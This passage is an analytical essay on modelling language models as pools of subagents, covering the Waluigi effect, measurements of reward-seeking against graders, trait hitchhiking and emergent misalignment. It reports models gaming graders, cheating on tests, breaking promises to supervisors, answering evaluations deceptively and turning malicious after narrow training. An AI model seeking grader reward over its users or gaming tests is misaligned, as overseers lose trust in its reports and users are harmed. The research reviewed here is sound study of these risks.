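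With a third outcome, the subagents can all gain. In Lee and colleagues' construction, all the subagents strongly favour one common outcome. Each also assigns a small probability to its own private outcome and a far smaller probability to the other subagents' private outcomes. Here is a version with two subagents.

| Outcome | Exercise alone | Music alone | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hike, then practice | 89.9% | 89.9% | 97.8% |
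| Full hike | 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Day at the piano | 0.1% | 10% | 1.1% |

Each subagent almost vetoes the other's private outcome, so the pool nearly always chooses the outcome they both like, and each gains about 0.13. A linear pool would leave the probability of the common outcome at 89.9% and give each private outcome about 5%, so each subagent would lose about 0.23.

The welfare gap equals the subagent's entropy, minus the pool's entropy, minus the divergence of the pool from the subagent. Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is, and the divergence is the same measure that determined which bettor won in the long run. In this example the gap is 0.33 − 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.13. So a subagent gains when the pool is much more predictable than the subagent and stays close to its tastes. A linear pool can't achieve this for all its members, because it is less predictable than its average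 member.

Some subagents can't gain under any weights. Suppose each of three subagents assigns 98% probability to a different one of three outcomes and 1% to each of the other two. However the weight is divided among them, the pool gives every outcome less than 98%, so all three lose. With equal weights, each loses about 3.0, far more than any subagent gained in the other examples.

A subagent can also gain while its own parts lose. Suppose Company is itself a pool of two equally weighted parts, one that wants to see Ana's hiking club and would hike 90% of the time, and one that wants to see her band and would hike 20% of the time. Together they pool to 60%. When Company joins Exercise, the chance of a hike rises to 71% and Company gains 0.04. But the hiking-club part loses 0.42 and the band part loses 0.71, because 71% is too low for one and too high for the other. Gains in this example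 don't pass down from one level to the next, which makes a theory of agents made of agents more complicated.

### Are predictions goals?

These results depend on treating a subagent's probabilities as its wishes, which often seems wrong. Giving rain a high probability is not the same as wanting rain. The interpretation can fail even when the probabilities describe choices. Someone who has porridge four days a week and eggs on the fifth may like variety, but by this measure she would be better off with porridge every day.

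The training objective is weaker support for treating a language model as a pool of subagents than it first appears. Training rewards a model for matching the text that people wrote, so if 80% of them wrote "hike", the model does best by giving "hike" a probability of 80%. A subagent whose welfare is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the outcome would instead prefer "hike" to come up every time.

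For the same reason, a subagent often doesn't need a coalition to gain. In the example with three outcomes, Exercise gains 0.13 by joining Music, but without a coalition it would gain 0.23 by always choosing the short hike with practice. Exercise and Company both prefer hiking, so if Ana always hiked, Exercise would gain 0.28 and Company 0.16. The pool that hurts Exercise is therefore not Pareto-optimal, and the impossibility result for two outcomes comes more from the pooling rule than from any conflict between the subagents.

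Harsanyi's coalition would avoid this waste. It would compute the same weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, here the logarithms of their probabilities, and then always choose the outcome with the highest total. The pool chooses that outcome more often than any other, but not every time. The pool has a single utility function, the logarithm of its own probabilities, but under this definition every distribution has one, so we can't use it to judge how coherent the model is.

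### Endless ways to split a model

The band and the hiking club are only one way to split Company. Parts that would hike 75% and 43% of the time also pool to 60%. You could even invent a part that would hike only 1% of the time, as long as you paired it with one that would hike 99.6% of the time.

Lee and colleagues prove that you can always split a distribution into any number of different subagents, with almost any weights, if it gives every outcome some probability. You can also fix some of the subagents in advance and still find others that complete the pool. So we learn nothing about a model by showing that its output equals a pool of an honest subagent and a deceptive one, because the same is true of every model.

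You could count only splits in which every subagent gains. This excludes some trivial cases, such as splitting a model into slightly altered copies of itself, which generally can't all gain. But if one such split exists, so do infinitely many others, because you can adjust the subagents slightly without changing the pool or eliminating any subagent's gain.

The theory does not require the subagents in its theorems to correspond to any circuit or persona that a researcher could find inside a trained model. It therefore describes what would follow if a model had such parts, and other evidence has to show whether a model has them.

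### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues use the theory to propose a mechanism for the Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. Some users and researchers have reported that after developers train a model to be helpful, it can become easier to elicit the opposite behaviour, often through role-play.

Suppose a model contains three personas. Helpful would give a helpful reply 90% of the time, Hostile 10% and Neutral 50%. Training raises Helpful's weight from 0.6 to 0.7, and the other weights can adjust in several ways.

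| | Helpful | Hostile | Neutral | Chance of a helpful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Behaviour stays the same | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 75% |
| Neutral gives up the weight | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 79% |
| Hostile gives up the weight | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 82% |

With these personas, Hostile's weight must double to cancel the push from Helpful if the model's behaviour has to stay the same. Two personas are anti-aligned if outcomes that are unusually likely under one tend to be unusually unlikely under the other. The theorem generalises the example: if you strengthen a benevolent persona but hold the model's overall behaviour nearly fixed, either anti-aligned personas gain weight or other aligned ones lose it. The calculation is a first-order approximation, so it holds for small changes in the weights.

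The second possibility weakens the result. If the model had another persona just like Helpful, you could move weight from one to the other without changing the model's behaviour or strengthening Hostile. Lee and colleagues also state a sharper version for a model with only one anti-aligned persona, in which no aligned or neutral persona loses weight. Its conditions contradict one another, because the weights add up to one. If only Hostile can lose weight, strengthening Helpful must weaken Hostile, which changes the model's behaviour even more. For the result to hold, a persona other than Hostile must lose weight, as Neutral does in the second row of the table.

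It is also unclear why behaviour should stay fixed, since developers train a model to be helpful because they want its behaviour to change. The paper gives two reasons. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier version, and if a model has a split that benefits every subagent, so do all sufficiently similar models. But the penalty only limits how far the model moves, and training can still make it more helpful within that limit. The second reason shows that a model still has such a split after a small enough change, but it doesn't show that training keeps changes small.

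Doubling Hostile's weight leaves the model in the table exactly as helpful as before. The extra weight matters only if it makes Hostile easier to bring out with a later prompt. People have reported this effect, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

According to a second theorem, developers should bring out the bad persona on purpose and then suppress it. To first order, how much a small adjustment can reduce the chance of harmful output depends on which directions the model can move in. Suppose the available directions allow a cut of 3 percentage points, and bringing out Waluigi adds an independent direction that would allow a cut of 4 by itself. By Pythagoras' theorem, the best combination allows a cut of 5. The geometry is sound, but the comparison ignores the training towards harmful output that a developer would first have to do to bring out the persona. That training might use up more of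 the permitted change than the new direction saves.

Lee and colleagues tested neither theorem on a real model. The closest evidence points the other way. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that researchers at OpenAI mixed a small share of conversations that reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness into a model's normal training. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks for problems such as deception and flattery. Hostile prompts that badly destabilised the ordinary model had much less effect on this one, and harmful retraining eroded its good traits less. This suggests that developers who strengthen a good persona in the usual way need not get a stronger bad one. It doesn't refute the theorem, because the researchers didn't hold the model's behaviour fixed.

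### The user and the grader

Much of the training of recent models is reinforcement learning, with an automated grader scoring the model's work. The grader is supposed to reward what users and developers want, so a model that cares about these people usually behaves like one that cares only about its score.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated a model's desire to please the grader from its desire to please users by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the grader's preference influences the model more than the users' preference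 does. Teaching the models only about the grader would not have worked, because a model that wanted to please users might assume that users liked whatever the grader liked.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each version was trained to please.

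They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often. Comparisons without the grader, such as users against leadership, changed relatively little. Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

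| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

We can treat the model as a logarithmic pool of two subagents, one that wants to please the grader and one that wants to please the leadership. Each contributes its log-odds, multiplied by its weight, to the total. Swapping the beliefs reverses both contributions, so the difference in log-odds between the two columns measures how far the subagent that pleases the grader outweighs the other. This difference is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. On this reading, training shifted weight towards the subagent that pleases the grader, much as observations shift weight towards the better predictor in Critch's coalition.

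But an agent with one goal could produce the same numbers. If the late version of o3 wanted only a high score, it would also break promises when it thought the grader rewarded that and keep them when it thought otherwise. You could tell the two apart by varying how much each party cares. A pool should side with the leadership when the leadership cares a lot and the grader hardly at all, but an agent that wants only a high score should never do so.

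Højmark and colleagues also found that training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding. Some models recognised the test. One reasoned that graders would reward siding with users, so its answer appeared to favour users even though it was chosen to satisfy a grader.

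The drift towards the grader may not happen in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. One project on one model can't show why the results differ, but it counts against the idea that any amount of this training turns a model into a score-seeker.

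### How unrewarded traits spread

A trait can become more common in training even if no grader rewards it. Suppose half of a model's answers are boastful and the grader ignores boasting, but the boastful answers happen to be better in other ways. They get an average reward of 0.7, while modest answers get 0.5. If training scaled each answer's frequency in proportion to its reward, the boastful share would rise from 50% to about 58%.

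*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this using the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a trait's average. In a toy model where reward depended only on an action's quality, a trait that tended to accompany high quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. A trait that no action displayed couldn't change. The study then tests how well the equation tracks traits in small language models.

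The equation's core is the same algebra that determines who gains in a logarithmic pool. The change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and how much more common each action becomes. Replacing the trait with a subagent's welfare, and training with joining the pool, gives the welfare gap. A subagent therefore gains if joining the pool tends to raise the probability of outcomes that the subagent likes.

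Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures in training that make traits more or less common. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about which traits will spread with comparable measurements. It doesn't require a model to have subagents, since a trait such as boasting can spread without any part of the model wanting to boast.

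Reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing it, may have an advantage over narrower habits because it helps in almost every task. Training on almost any task can strengthen it, while a habit that helps only with spreadsheets gains only from training on spreadsheets. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, and the rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

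### One character or several

If a model contains distinct personas, training it on one narrow task might strengthen a whole persona. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes experiments that seem to fit this idea. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it became malicious in general. For example, it advised a bored user to take random expired medicines. In follow-up work, a model that had learned to call birds by their 19th-century names also began to express 19th-century views about women.

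Other training has had narrower effects. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find, many of which seemed to reward cheating. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks, but otherwise it behaved as well as the ordinary version. For example, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but it would do such things if a prompt said its work would be graded and it could see a grader.

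A pool of subagents can describe both results. In Lee and colleagues' theory, the subagents' probabilities depend on the text so far, so a cheating subagent could strongly influence the output when a grader is present and hardly affect it otherwise. But a description this flexible can fit almost anything. A single agent that had learned to seek a high score when graded and to be decent otherwise would behave the same way.

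Evidence from inside the model could help decide between them. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Fable 5 against an internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. So the model uses information about the grader. This doesn't show that some part of the model has the goal of pleasing the grader, since a single agent could use the same information. Better evidence for a subagent would be a component whose removal stopped the model from cheating but left it able to describe exactly what the grader rewarded.
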